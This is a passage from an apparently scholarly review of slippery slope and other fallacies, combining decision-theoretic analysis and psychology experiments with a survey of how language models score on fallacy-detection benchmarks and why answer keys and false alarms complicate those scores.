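Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, use decision theory to measure the strength of a slippery slope argument. Decision theory evaluates an action by how probable each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. A slippery slope argument is therefore stronger when the final outcome is more probable once someone takes the first step, and when that outcome would be worse.

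Their examples vary one factor at a time. The claim that banning automatic weapons is a first step towards a communist state is weak, because hardly anyone thinks the ban would lead to one. "Legalising cocaine will increase heroin consumption" seems stronger than the same claim about cannabis, because the link is more plausible. "Legalising cannabis will increase heroin consumption" is stronger than "legalising cannabis will increase listening to reggae", even if both outcomes are equally likely, because heroin is more harmful.

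Corner and colleagues tested whether people judge slippery slope arguments this way. They asked 60 psychology students at Cardiff University to rate four arguments from 0 (unconvincing) to 10 (very convincing), on identity cards, newspaper deliveries to a small shop, voluntary euthanasia, and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. The euthanasia argument always opposed legalisation because of what it would lead to. In one version, the British Medical Association warned that clear guidelines would be hard to write, which made the predicted outcome seem likely. In another, it reported that most hospital patients were unconcerned. The predicted outcome was either more "medical murder", meaning euthanasia without the patient's consent, or other patients coming to feel that their lives were less worthwhile.

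The students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was more likely and when it was worse. Decision theory also predicts that probability matters more when the outcome is worse, because it multiplies the two. The experiment didn't detect that effect. Corner and colleagues suspected that the experiment had too few participants, and they report finding the effect in later work.

These ratings show what persuades students, but bad arguments can persuade people too. A second experiment therefore looked for evidence that slopes are sometimes real. Another 60 students read about an invented Finnish scheme that protects land with an unusually high number of large animal species. Areas with 224 and 259 species had qualified for protection, and areas with 114 and 149 had not. Half the students learned that a further area had also qualified, and then decided whether to protect an area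 with 179 species. When the further area had 194 species, 11 of 15 students protected the one with 179, but when it had 218, none of 15 did. The other half read that protecting the further area was still only a proposal, and rated a slope argument that protecting it would lead to protecting the area with 179. They found the argument more convincing when the further area had 194 species than when it had 218 (average ratings of 4 and 2.6).

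Accepting one borderline case can therefore make people more willing to accept the next. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports three further experiments that supported this explanation. Slope arguments were stronger when the first step and the final outcome were more alike. The experiments are better evidence for precedent and vague-boundary slopes than for causal ones. Also, counting animal species does not provoke the moral resistance that people feel towards killing patients.

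Some critics would prefer that people stop using slippery slope arguments. *Evaluating the Meta-Slope* (Corner and Hahn, 2007) examines the philosopher David Enoch's argument against using them. His argument is itself a slippery slope argument, so if it is good, at least one slippery slope argument is good.

### A chain of four links

Most slippery slope arguments have several links, and the final outcome is less probable than any single uncertain link suggests. Suppose a parliament is considering euthanasia for dying patients who ask for it. An opponent predicts that parliament will later extend the law to chronically ill people, that courts will let relatives ask on behalf of patients who cannot speak, that hospitals will start suggesting euthanasia to relatives, and that doctors will kill patients who would have wanted to live. Each of these four links has a probability given that the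 earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the four probabilities gives the probability of the final outcome.

| Chain reaches | Each link 0.8 | Each link 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Link 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Link 2 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Link 3 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Link 4 (the bad end) | 0.41 | 0.81 |

Suppose also that we rate the harm of the final outcome at 100 and the benefit of the first step, relief for dying patients, at 60 on the same scale. The expected harm is the harm multiplied by its probability. If each link has a probability of 0.8, the expected harm is 41, which is less than the benefit, so the slope argument does not justify rejecting the law. If each link has a probability of 0.95, the expected harm is 81, and the argument succeeds. Two sides that agree about every value could therefore reach opposite verdicts because one considers each link "likely" and the other "very likely".

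The result also depends on how bad the end is. If we rated the harm at 200, the expected harm would be 82 even at 0.8 a link, and the opponent would win. If the end is catastrophic enough, a small probability of reaching it is sufficient. The result depends too on what would happen without the first step. Suppose the harm is rated at 100 and there is a 0.3 chance that doctors would end up killing such patients anyway. Then at 0.95 a link the law would add only 0.51 to the probability and 51 to the expected harm, and the argument would fail again.

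Walton and the philosopher John Pollock favour Theophrastus' rule over multiplication. Under this rule, a chain of deductively linked arguments is no weaker than its weakest link. If every link in this slope had a strength of 0.8, the rule would give the end a strength of at least 0.8. Using that figure as a probability would make the expected harm at least 80 and change the verdict.

Hahn and Oaksford reject the weakest-link rule because it would make some good scientific reasoning worthless. Physicists infer that electrons exist from tracks in a cloud chamber. The premise that the tracks are signs of electrons presupposes that electrons exist, so it can never be more probable than the conclusion. Under the weakest-link rule, seeing the tracks could never increase anyone's confidence in electrons. For the euthanasia chain, simple counting shows why the probabilities should be multiplied.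 If 1,000 parliaments passed the law and each of the four links held eight times in ten, about 410 would reach the bad outcome, not the 800 implied by the weakest-link rule.

### Invented probabilities

Hahn and Oaksford argue that these probabilities can be as rough as the decision allows. They are answering an objection from Walton and Robert Ennis, who say that assigning numbers to premises demands an exactness that people usually lack. Someone could use only five values, including 0.1 for "very unlikely", 0.75 for "likely" and 0.9 for "almost certain", and check whether the decision changes between them. With a harm of 100 and a benefit of 60, the break-even probability is about 0.88 per link, so someone who finds each link almost certain should reject the law, while someone who finds each link only likely should not.

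An arguer can also make up a rough probability. If an opponent of euthanasia says 0.95 without evidence, the multiplication is still correct and the conclusion still follows from the figures. The argument is well formed but unsupported. Evidence from countries that have legalised euthanasia could make it a good argument without changing its structure, or could show that one of the links hardly ever holds.

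Hahn and Oaksford treat probabilities as degrees of belief, so an argument can be strong for a listener who got the figure of 0.95 from a rumour. His belief explains why the argument persuades him, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree. Stancu therefore combines their account with van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rules for a reasonable discussion. On Stancu's reading, an arguer breaks those rules by predicting a bad consequence without giving any further reason to expect it. The bare claim that legal euthanasia will lead to more "medical murder" is then a fallacy, whereas the version with the warning about guidelines at least offers a reason that someone can check.

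### What an annotator has to know

No one can identify a false dilemma or a fallacious slippery slope from its form alone. In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) point out that slippery slope arguments have the same structure as arguments that people widely accept, and they attribute the problem to content. False dilemmas have the same valid form as ordinary reasoning by elimination. The definition that Pan and colleagues tested misses false dilemmas, because their premises entail their conclusions, and wrongly labels good slippery slope arguments as fallacies, because their premises make the final outcome likely but don't guarantee it.

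The label therefore depends on facts that may not be in the text. To identify a false dilemma, an annotator has to know which options people actually had, and whether the speaker was describing a real situation or stipulating a hypothetical one. To identify a fallacious slippery slope, the annotator has to know how likely each step is to lead to the next, and that estimate can change as evidence comes in. For example, a prediction about euthanasia may have been a guess before any country legalised it, but decades later there may be good evidence for or against it.

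Slippery slope fallacies are hard to label in short examples. Suppose an annotator is labelling the sentence "If we legalise voluntary euthanasia, doctors will end up killing patients who want to live, so we should not legalise it." If she judges only the text, she'll call it fallacious because it gives no reason to think legalisation would lead to those killings. By that standard, nearly every one-sentence slope argument is a fallacy, including "Don't give a recovering alcoholic a drink, because he may start drinking heavily again", where most readers can supply the reason themselves. If she fills in the missing support from her own knowledge, her label partly reflects what she believes about euthanasia.

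A model trained or tested on such labels can score well by treating "either ... or" and "will lead to" as signs of a fallacy, but it will then wrongly flag sound arguments that use the same wording. The same problem affects tests of resistance that report a score for each fallacy. If a model changes its verdict after reading a slippery slope argument, the tester has to know whether the argument's steps were well supported before counting the change as a failure.

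## How well models detect and name fallacies

A language model's score on a fallacy test depends heavily on where the arguments come from. Teachers invent examples that make the fault easy for students to see, while people arguing about migration on social media often leave part of their argument unstated. The widely used LOGIC dataset consists mainly of teachers' examples. It also tests only whether a model can classify fallacies, not whether it can detect them.

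### Where the arguments come from

Jin and colleagues published the LOGIC dataset in 2022. It contains 2,449 short statements and dialogues from educational websites such as study.com, each labelled with one of 13 types of fallacy. It has no label for sound arguments. Equivocation, circular reasoning and false dilemma have their own labels, but slippery slopes fall under hasty generalisation, so scores on LOGIC don't show how well a model recognises them.

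FALLACIES, a dataset by Hong and colleagues, covers 232 types of fallacy. In *MAFALDA*, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) describe its contents as toy examples generated by GPT-4, and they consider 232 types too many for a person to handle. Their own dataset of the same name merges earlier collections, including material from LOGIC, Reddit comments and American political debates. They labelled 200 of the texts by hand, marked the sentences that contain each of 260 fallacies, and wrote a justification for every label. Their list has more than 20 types, including false dilemma. They merged begging the question with circular reasoning because the definitions were so similar.

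MAFALDA defines a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Pan and colleagues got poor results when they put this definition in a prompt. The definition also doesn't fit MAFALDA's own labels. One of its examples of circular reasoning, that we know God exists because he made everything, is valid, so it wouldn't count as a fallacy under the definition.

CoCoLoFa (Yeh, Wan and Huang, 2024) is a dataset of comments on news articles that crowd workers wrote with a language model's help, so the fallacies are deliberate. Other datasets use what people wrote or said of their own accord. Sahai and colleagues collected Reddit comments, with labels that include false dilemma and slippery slope. Goffredo and colleagues labelled six types of fallacy, including slippery slope, in televised debates from American presidential campaigns between 1960 and 2016.

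All the scores below come from datasets of mixed or mostly nonmoral arguments. Some items are moral arguments, particularly in political material, but the labels record only the type of fallacy, not whether the conclusion is about what someone ought to do. Nobody can therefore calculate a separate score for moral arguments from the published results.

### Scores from before 2025

The oldest results are now mainly of historical interest. The best model that Hong and colleagues tested averaged about 34% accuracy on FALLACIES. In 2024, using prompts without worked examples, Pan and colleagues reached a macro F1 of 50.5% on LOGIC, 81.1% on the Reddit comments and 44.5% on the presidential debates. Macro F1 averages over the fallacy types, so rare types count as much as common ones. These differences between datasets are larger than most of the gains researchers have since obtained from better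 prompts. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the datasets offer different numbers of types to choose from.

### Yes-or-no rules

*Follow My Lead* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explicit rules help models name fallacies. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the fallacy in one example of each of the 232 types in FALLACIES. The baseline prompt already included a description and a logical form for every type.

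In one alternative, the model first decided whether the fallacy was formal or informal, then picked a group such as ambiguity or irrelevance, and finally picked the type. For a rule-based alternative, language models turned each fallacy's description into a short series of yes-or-no questions with expected answers, which the researchers checked and revised in three rounds. The tested model had to work through the questions for each fallacy and return the first type for which all its answers matched the expected ones.

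The last version added a list, written in the programming language Prolog, of fallacies that models tend to confuse. After finding its first matches, the model looked up the related types, worked through the questions for those types too, and chose the best fit.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of all types | 42.2% | 44.0% | 43.5% |
| Choice in stages | 25.9% | 25.9% | 24.6% |
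| Yes-or-no rules | 55.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% |
| Rules and list of related types | 62.9% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

The staged choice did worst because models usually went wrong when picking the group. They could revise that choice later but seldom did. The rules alone raised Claude's accuracy by 13 points and lowered the other two models' accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that Claude follows instructions better and favours particular labels less. That may be right, but they did not test it separately. Stopping at the first match could also lower accuracy, since several types may fit the same example.

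All three models did best with the list of related types, gaining 20.7, 3.8 and 8.7 points over the baseline. A fourth model, o4-mini, performed almost exactly like GPT-4o. However, Wang and colleagues built the list from mistakes that models had made on the same 232 examples. For instance, models had confused the accent fallacy, which changes a statement's meaning by stressing a word, with contextomy, which does so by changing the context. The list therefore gave models the comparisons relevant to the examples they had got wrong. Without a test on new examples, it is unclear how much of the gain would remain, so Claude's improvement from the rules alone is more reliable evidence.

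The answer key also makes models look somewhat worse than they are. FALLACIES has a type for appeal to emotion and separate types for appeals to anger and fear, so an answer can be correct but too general. In the final version, the expected label was Claude's second choice in 39% of its errors. Each type appears only once, so a result for any single fallacy would depend on one example.

### Patterns and similar examples

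*Beyond Logical Forms*, from June 2026, describes a method that draws patterns from labelled examples. Llama-3.3-70B explained why each training example in LOGIC committed its labelled fallacy. Another model, o4-mini, then read the examples and explanations for each fallacy type and wrote general patterns, keeping words such as "because" and replacing the subject matter with placeholders. One pattern is "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven." The researchers kept about three to six patterns per type, choosing those that worked best on a validation set, and added them to the prompt.

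They compared this prompt with one that only listed the fallacies' names, and with several others. For one of these, a program searched the training examples for those most similar to the argument and put one example of each type into the prompt. The figures are accuracy on LOGIC's 299 test items.

| Model | Names only | Names and definitions | With patterns | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
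| o4-mini | 61.7% | 62.1% | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 65.0% | 73.2% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7% | 62.2% | 70.5% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55.8% | 59.1% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 60.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |

Definitions made little difference, presumably because the models had read many of them in training. Standard logical forms from a reference website also helped little, raising accuracy by 0 to 4.4 points. Patterns raised every model's accuracy, by 8.5 points on average. The best result was 74.2%, for o4-mini with patterns, similar examples and explanations.

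Similar examples alone raised scores by 8.4 points on average, almost exactly as much as patterns did. Randomly chosen examples gave no average gain, so the similarity matters. The researchers also replaced the content words before searching, so that the program would find arguments with a similar structure. Those examples helped every model less, although errors in the replacement may be partly responsible. Much of LOGIC therefore seems solvable by noticing that an argument resembles a familiar example, but a new argument about euthanasia might not resemble any.

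The evidence is modest for the paper's conclusion that the patterns carry over to other datasets. On the Reddit comments, patterns from LOGIC raised o4-mini's accuracy from 82.8% to 84.7%, a difference of about two comments in a test set of 105. On the presidential debates, they lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 65.5%, though macro F1 rose from 50.8% to 56.3%. Emotional language made up 62.5% of the debate test set, so always giving that answer would have come within five points of o4-mini's accuracy with the plain prompt. With similar examples from the debates themselves, accuracy was much higher, at 81.7%.

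### Asking the model to reason

In *Beyond Logical Forms*, when the models were given only the names of the fallacies, GPT-4o equalled the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on LOGIC and slightly beat another, o4-mini. With patterns added, GPT-4o beat both. These accuracy figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning models did better across all its experiments.

Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, combined 33 existing datasets into a test of 46 tasks, such as finding the premises in a text or rating an argument's quality. One task is to name the fallacies in LOGIC. Each model answered with no examples, with four random examples, and with an instruction to think step by step before answering. They report these macro F1 scores for three models whose weights are public:

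| Model | No examples | Four examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-22b | 28.3% | 36.8% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-32b | 40.2% | 42.7% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 48.3% | 51.4% | 30.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning roughly halved Qwen's score and cut Llama's by more than a third. These drops may have little to do with how well the models recognize fallacies. On 78% of the items in the benchmark's five reasoning tasks, Qwen reached its length limit before answering, and the researchers assigned those items random labels. Llama sometimes settled on a fallacy but didn't give the label in the required format. In *Beyond Logical Forms*, requiring a two-sentence explanation with each answer barely changed the same Llama model's accuracy, which was 56.1% with the explanation and 55.8% without it.

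When given no examples, Llama scores close to the 47.7% macro F1 in *Beyond Logical Forms* in Ajjour and colleagues' test. The two research groups used different prompts, so it is unlikely that poor prompt wording explains either score.

### Posts from social media

A competition on Italian posts tested the newest models. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes its dataset, Faina, which has 1,440 Twitter posts from 2019 to 2022 about migration, climate change and public health. Each post may contain several fallacies or none. A system had to list every type of fallacy it found in each of 288 test posts, so the task combines detection with classification. The 20 types include circular reasoning, false dilemma and slippery slope, but not equivocation.

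One of the teams, UNICA, used a closed OpenAI model from the GPT-5 generation. For each post, a program searched the training data for similar posts and put them in the prompt with their labels. Another team, TiGRO, trained an encoder, a smaller model that assigns labels and does not write text. TiGRO's best system won with a micro F1 of 56.4%, and UNICA's reached 49.7%. Micro F1 pools all the labels, so common types such as loaded language dominate it. Macro F1 reversed the order, with 36.8% for UNICA and 33.4% for TiGRO, because the OpenAI model coped better with rare types. The F1 scores for individual types vary widely:

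| Type | UNICA's best system | TiGRO's best system | Best of all 16 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 0% | 0% | 13.0% |
| False dilemma | 18.4% | 0% | 18.4% |
| Slippery slope | 48.0% | 25.0% | 48.0% |
| Loaded language | 73.3% | 71.3% | 73.3% |

Fourteen of the 16 entries did not correctly identify any cases of circular reasoning. The test set is small, so this result may reflect only a handful of posts. In *Beyond Logical Forms*, by contrast, all six models named circular reasoning more accurately than any other type of fallacy.

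The difference probably comes from the examples. A typical item in LOGIC is the argument that the Bible is true because God exists, and that God exists because the Bible says so. A reader can find the circularity by comparing the two halves of the sentence. People rarely argue like that in earnest. In the argument that executions are wrong because they are murder, the circularity isn't visible because the disputed judgement is part of the meaning of "murder". A high score for circular reasoning on LOGIC is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice begging the question in a moral argument.

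False dilemmas may be hard for a similar reason. In one of MAFALDA's examples, a politician says that you must either support his candidacy or be against America, and the words "either" and "or" make the two options explicit. In another, "Are you for America? Vote for me!", the reader has to infer that anyone who votes otherwise is against America. Slippery slope arguments usually have to state the bad outcome, which gives a model more explicit evidence of the fallacy and may explain the higher score.

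Models released in 2026 may do much better, but these studies did not test any. The GPT-5 generation is recent enough for its weak results to matter, but those results come from one prompt, in Italian, on short, often sarcastic posts.

### Equivocation

Equivocation has the least evidence and some of the worst results. *Beyond Logical Forms* divides LOGIC's 13 fallacy types into eight with a fairly recognisable structure, such as circular reasoning and false dilemma, and five that depend more on meaning and context, including equivocation. When models had to match each argument to a pattern, their accuracy was on average 22% lower on the second group. GPT-4.1-mini identified none of the equivocations, but there may have been only a few, since LOGIC's types are uneven in size. The paper gives no equivocation scores for the other five models.

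This failure is expected, because the method's patterns replace content words with placeholders, which can hide a change in a word's meaning. The logical translation in Ryu and colleagues' system can hide it too. Searching for similar examples would not help much either, unless one happened to shift the meaning of the same word.

### When annotators disagree

Models are sometimes marked wrong for answers that a reasonable person could defend. *Beyond Logical Forms* includes an exchange in which a teaching assistant wants to give a few extra points to students who completed an unexpectedly hard assignment. The professor replies that if everyone gets a perfect score for no reason, students won't work hard in future. LOGIC labels this an extension fallacy, which means attacking an exaggerated version of the other person's proposal. Four models gave four different answers:

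- o4-mini agreed with the key.
- GPT-4.1-mini saw an unsupported chain of escalating events, in effect a slippery slope.
- Llama chose false cause.
- Gemma chose a deductive fallacy.

Gemma's answer is clearly wrong, because the pattern it cited doesn't match the argument. But GPT-4.1-mini identified a real weakness, since the professor exaggerates the proposal and predicts a bad outcome without support.

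When o4-mini listed its five best patterns for each argument in LOGIC, the first led to the right label 66.7% of the time. At least one of the first two did so 75.1% of the time, and at least one of the five did so 88.5% of the time. Some of that increase would come from extra guesses alone, but it also suggests that many errors occur where two labels are plausible.

People also disagree about labels. Helwe and colleagues collected agreement figures from earlier datasets, measured with Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic. Annotators who only had to spot ad hominem attacks reached 0.79. Agreement on the Reddit comments was 0.515, ranging from 0.38 to 0.64 depending on the fallacy. Annotators who marked propaganda techniques in news articles began at 0.26 and reached 0.60 after reconciling their differences. Reconciling produces a single answer key but doesn't show that the rejected answers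 were wrong.

MAFALDA allows several correct labels for the same passage. One text predicts that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. An annotator who thinks the two results are unconnected may call this a false cause. Another may think the earlier win helps by making the candidate better known, and object only that the argument ignores other factors. The answer key lists both labels, and a model gets credit for either. A model that marks only some of the right sentences gets partial credit.

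The answer key can also list "no fallacy" as an alternative. One annotator reads "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" as a sensible warning, while another, who knows that the virus does not spread on surfaces, reads it as an appeal to fear. A model loses no points for answering "no fallacy" here. This is fair, but the item no longer tests whether the model can detect the fallacy. Many moral arguments, including slippery slope arguments about euthanasia, would fall into this category.

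Faina has two complete sets of labels, one from each of two experts. The experts labelled every post, discussed their differences to correct mistakes, and kept the disagreements that remained. Ramponi and Tonelli treat both sets as equally valid and average each system's scores over them. One post says that, according to an American study, a mutation spreads four times faster. Both experts labelled it as an appeal to authority and vagueness, but one added hasty generalisation and evasion of the burden of proof, while the other added doubt.

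The highest-scoring answer for this post would give all five labels, which neither expert did. Its F1 would be 89% against one expert's key and 75% against the other's, an average of 82%. UNICA's 49.7% is therefore closer to the best achievable score than to 100%. Disagreement between the experts cannot explain a zero for circular reasoning, however, because a system that recognised even one case on either key would have scored above zero.

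Answer keys that allow only one label hide this problem, as with a moral argument from LOGIC that Ajjour and colleagues discuss. The speaker claims that there must be objective right and wrong, and asks how else one could judge the torture of babies for fun. The correct label in the key is appeal to emotion. Llama-3.3-70b answered false dilemma, on the grounds that the argument ignores views such as moral relativism. Ajjour and colleagues count this as an error and attribute it to difficulty with emotional language. Llama's answer seems at least as good as the key's, because the argument does leave out the position that cruelty is wrong although morality is not objective. A philosopher might reject both labels and argue that our certainty about such cases is a legitimate reason to believe in objective morality.

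## Telling a fallacy from a sound argument that resembles it

A detector that calls every argument fallacious catches every fallacy, so a test of detection also has to include sound arguments.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 arguments, 100 of them fallacious. If it catches 95% of the fallacies and wrongly flags 30% of the sound arguments, it makes 95 correct flags and 270 wrong ones, so only 26% of its flags are right. Catching the other five fallacies would raise that figure to just 27%. For half its flags to be right, the model would have to cut the share of sound arguments it wrongly flags to about 11%.

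The same model would score much higher on a test with 500 fallacious and 500 sound arguments, with a precision of 76% and an F1 of 84%.

The false alarm rate also depends on which fallacy-free texts the test includes. A model can easily tell that directions to a railway station contain no fallacy, but it needs more skill to recognize that an argument is sound when it resembles a fallacious one.

### A moral pair

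Suppose some doctors are discussing a patient with an inherited disease that his daughter may share. One of them argues:

> We have not asked him to tell her. Offering her a test would reveal his illness. Either we break his confidence, or she starts a family without knowing the risk. She has to know, so we must break his confidence.

This is a false dilemma, because the doctors could ask him to tell her. The sound counterpart changes only the opening sentence:

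> We have asked him many times to tell her, and he refuses. Offering her a test would reveal his illness. Either we break his confidence, or she starts a family without knowing the risk. She has to know, so we must break his confidence.

To tell the two versions apart, a detector has to connect what the opening sentence says about the patient with the "either ... or" premise. His refusal removes the option that the fallacious version leaves out. The detector also has to keep any view about medical confidentiality out of its judgment. Someone who thinks doctors must never break a confidence will reject both conclusions, but she can do that by denying that the daughter's need to know comes first. That moral disagreement doesn't make the sound version fallacious.

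A model that reacts only to the words "either ... or" will give both versions the same answer, so it gets exactly one right in each pair and scores 50% overall. If a tester gives credit only when both answers are correct, the model scores zero, while coin-flipping would score 25%.

### Jokes and ordinary sentences

In *Socrates or Smartypants* (AAAI 2026), Xu, Ding and colleagues tested detection using sound items that were much easier to tell from fallacies. Their dataset, SmartyPat-Bench, comes from a Reddit forum where people post joke questions about science. Starting from 251,052 posts, they filtered out unsuitable ones, took the 2,500 with the most upvotes and kept 502 fallacious ones. They labelled each with one or more of 14 types of fallacy. One post asks why meteors always land in craters, which reverses cause and effect. For sound items, they took 502 ordinary sentences of similar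 length from large collections of web text.

They also built a program, SmartyPat, to generate more fallacies. For each of 11 types, they wrote Prolog rules that describe the faulty pattern. Claude 3.7 supplied facts that fit the rules, and a language model turned the results into sentences. One pattern covers reading "lather, rinse, repeat" on a shampoo bottle as an instruction to wash forever.

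The nine models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. All missed very few fallacies but flagged many sound sentences. Claude 3.7, for example, flagged the advice that beginners should start with a flat board as too general. DeepSeek-V3 had the best F1, 0.934, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.85. Because the models missed so few fallacies, these scores correspond to false alarm rates of roughly 14% for V3 and a third for R1.

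Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models over-analyse harmless sentences, but only the results for the two DeepSeek models clearly support this. Claude 3.7 scored slightly lower with extended thinking (0.863) than without it (0.873). The reasoning model o3-mini ranked third of the nine models, and three of the four lowest-scoring models were not reasoning models.

For classification, Xu and colleagues gave a model one point if its first label was correct, half a point if its second was, and so on, and subtracted the same amounts for wrong labels. Every model's total was negative, with o3-mini scoring highest at −8. Reasoning seems to help with classification, though not in every comparison. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 (−129 against −174), and Claude 3.7 scored slightly higher with extended thinking than without it (−236 against −254), but Claude did better without extended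 thinking on the generated fallacies.

The dataset also has 189 equivocation labels, far more than most datasets. Models included the correct label in 51% (Llama 3.1) to 89% (DeepSeek-R1) of these cases. But the equivocation in a pun is meant to be noticed, while in a moral argument such as Warren's example about "human being", the speaker may not realize that the term has changed meaning.

The false alarms are a bad sign, because the models flagged sentences that hardly resemble fallacies. The high F1 scores are weaker evidence of skill, since a model could get many items right just by distinguishing jokes from ordinary prose.

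### Sound arguments with the same pattern

In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) looked for sound arguments that resemble fallacies in four existing datasets, including CoCoLoFa and MAFALDA. Two annotators read 183 items labelled non-fallacious in those datasets. Only three used the same pattern of reasoning as one of the fallacies under study without committing it. The others were fragments, bare opinions and arguments of other kinds.

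The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash write sound counterparts that kept the topic, conclusion and pattern of reasoning of the fallacious comments. For instance, if a climate argument relies on a talk-show host, its counterpart can rely on a climatologist. Three other annotators checked 72 of the new arguments and judged 67 sound.

In August 2026, the researchers tested three language models with thinking switched off. The prompt listed eight fallacies and asked the model to name the one in the argument or answer "none". The table shows the share of arguments each model labeled fallacious.

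| Model | CoCoLoFa's own non-fallacious comments | Sound counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

A small classifier trained on CoCoLoFa did much worse on the counterparts than its original score suggested. Its false alarm rate was 58.9% on the counterparts, compared with 16.6% on the dataset's own comments.

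The pattern changed when the prompt asked only whether the argument committed a fallacy. All three language models flagged the sound counterparts less often than CoCoLoFa's own comments, by 7.7 points for Sonnet, 33.2 for Haiku and 25.6 for Qwen. This is probably because many ordinary comments are poorly argued but don't fit any of the eight named fallacies. Sound counterparts are therefore not always harder for a model to classify, and a false alarm rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

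Singh and colleagues argue that detectors recognise a pattern of reasoning without judging whether the arguer uses it properly. To test this, they also generated arguments on the same topics that used different patterns of reasoning. The three language models named the original fallacy for the sound counterparts 25 to 46 percentage points more often than for these other arguments. This is good evidence that the pattern determines which fallacy a model names when it names one. It doesn't show that the models ignore soundness, because Sonnet 5 correctly found no fallacy in 62% of the counterparts.

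### Training on matched pairs

A detector might learn the difference if its training data included both a sound and a fallacious version of the same argument. *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) tried this with 703 pairs of arguments written by GPT-4. The two arguments in each pair were supposed to differ only in whether the reasoning was sound. Singh trained DeBERTa, a small model that assigns labels, on CoCoLoFa alone and then on CoCoLoFa with the pairs added.

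The test set had 150 fallacious and 150 sound arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the sound ones contained phrases such as "experts say" or "therefore" that might mislead a detector. Training on three copies of each pair cut the number of sound arguments that the model wrongly flagged as fallacious from 96 (64%) to 40 (26.7%).

Singh also tested two Llama models from 2024. The table's last column applies each recall and false alarm rate to a set of arguments in which one in ten is fallacious.

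| Model | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 | Accusations that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, CoCoLoFa only | 84.0% | 64.0% | 67.7% | 13% |
| DeBERTa, with pairs | 95.3% | 26.7% | 85.9% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, detailed prompt | 98.0% | 9.3% | 94.5% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, simple question | 98.7% | 54.0% | 78.1% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, detailed prompt | 98.7% | 18.7% | 90.8% | 37% |
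| Llama-3.3-70B, simple question | 100% | 74.0% | 73.0% | 13% |

Without the pairs, DeBERTa's F1 was 67.7%, barely above the 67% that a program would get by flagging every argument. The simple question, "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?", is close to what an ordinary user might type. With that prompt, the larger Llama caught every fallacy but also flagged three-quarters of the sound arguments.

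The improvement from the pairs is large, but it comes from one training run and one small test set. Many of the pairs may also be too easy. In one pair, both arguments start from the premise that a man hasn't eaten for 12 hours. The conclusion is that he is probably hungry in the sound version, and that he must be a terrible guitar player in the fallacious one. A model can reject the fallacious version because it is absurd, but it can't do that with the argument about the patient's daughter, since neither version is absurd.

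After the training, DeBERTa still tended to flag reasonable warnings about conflicts of interest as ad hominem attacks, and slippery slope arguments backed by evidence as unfounded. Both kinds of argument are common in moral debate. Singh also says the model missed an appeal to pity when it accepted an argument to think of the children who would suffer if a charity programme were not approved. But the suffering that the programme could prevent is a good reason to approve it, so the model's answer seems at least as defensible as the one in the answer key.

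### Touché 2026

*Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) describes a dataset made for Touché, a series of competitions on analysing arguments, from the Reddit comments that Sahai and colleagues had collected. The organisers chose each non-fallacious argument because its reasoning resembles one of eight types of fallacy, including false dilemma and slippery slope. A legitimate appeal to an expert, for example, resembles a fallacious appeal to authority.

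Teams could use a "base" version of each comment, rewritten only so that it made sense on its own, or an "enhanced" version. Whoever produced the enhanced text knew the correct label. In the organisers' example, someone criticises Honda after trouble with two cars. The enhanced version adds that two cars are all the proof anyone needs and that every Honda on the road is a ticking time bomb.

In the official results from Touché (2026), the best system on the base text caught 78.3% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 16.9% of the sound arguments. Its macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for the fallacious and sound classes, was 80.7%. The organisers' language-model baseline flagged 77% of the fallacious arguments and 77% of the sound ones, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

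The best macro F1 on the enhanced text was 95.7%, and a simple program based on word frequencies reached 88.4%. Such a program can't check whether a sample is large enough or an expert is qualified. Its high score suggests that the rewriting added wording that hints at the label, so the base results are more reliable.

Even the base version may be easier than a test with closely matched counterparts. Singh and colleagues' CoCoLoFa-trained classifier flagged 26.2% of Touché's sound arguments as fallacious, compared with 16.3% of ordinary non-fallacious Reddit comments and 42.9% of the counterparts written to match fallacious Reddit comments.

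Touché also labels each argument as practical, if it is about whether a course of action is desirable, or epistemic, if it supports a judgement about how things are. The published detection scores don't separate the two, but the labels for the test set are public, so a team could check whether its system makes more errors on practical arguments. Judging from the scores, only 19 of the 118 sound test arguments are practical, so one extra false alarm would raise the rate for that group by about five percentage points. Practical arguments also include non-moral ones, such as advice on which used car to buy, so any difference might not apply to moral arguments.

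### Who seems to have written the argument

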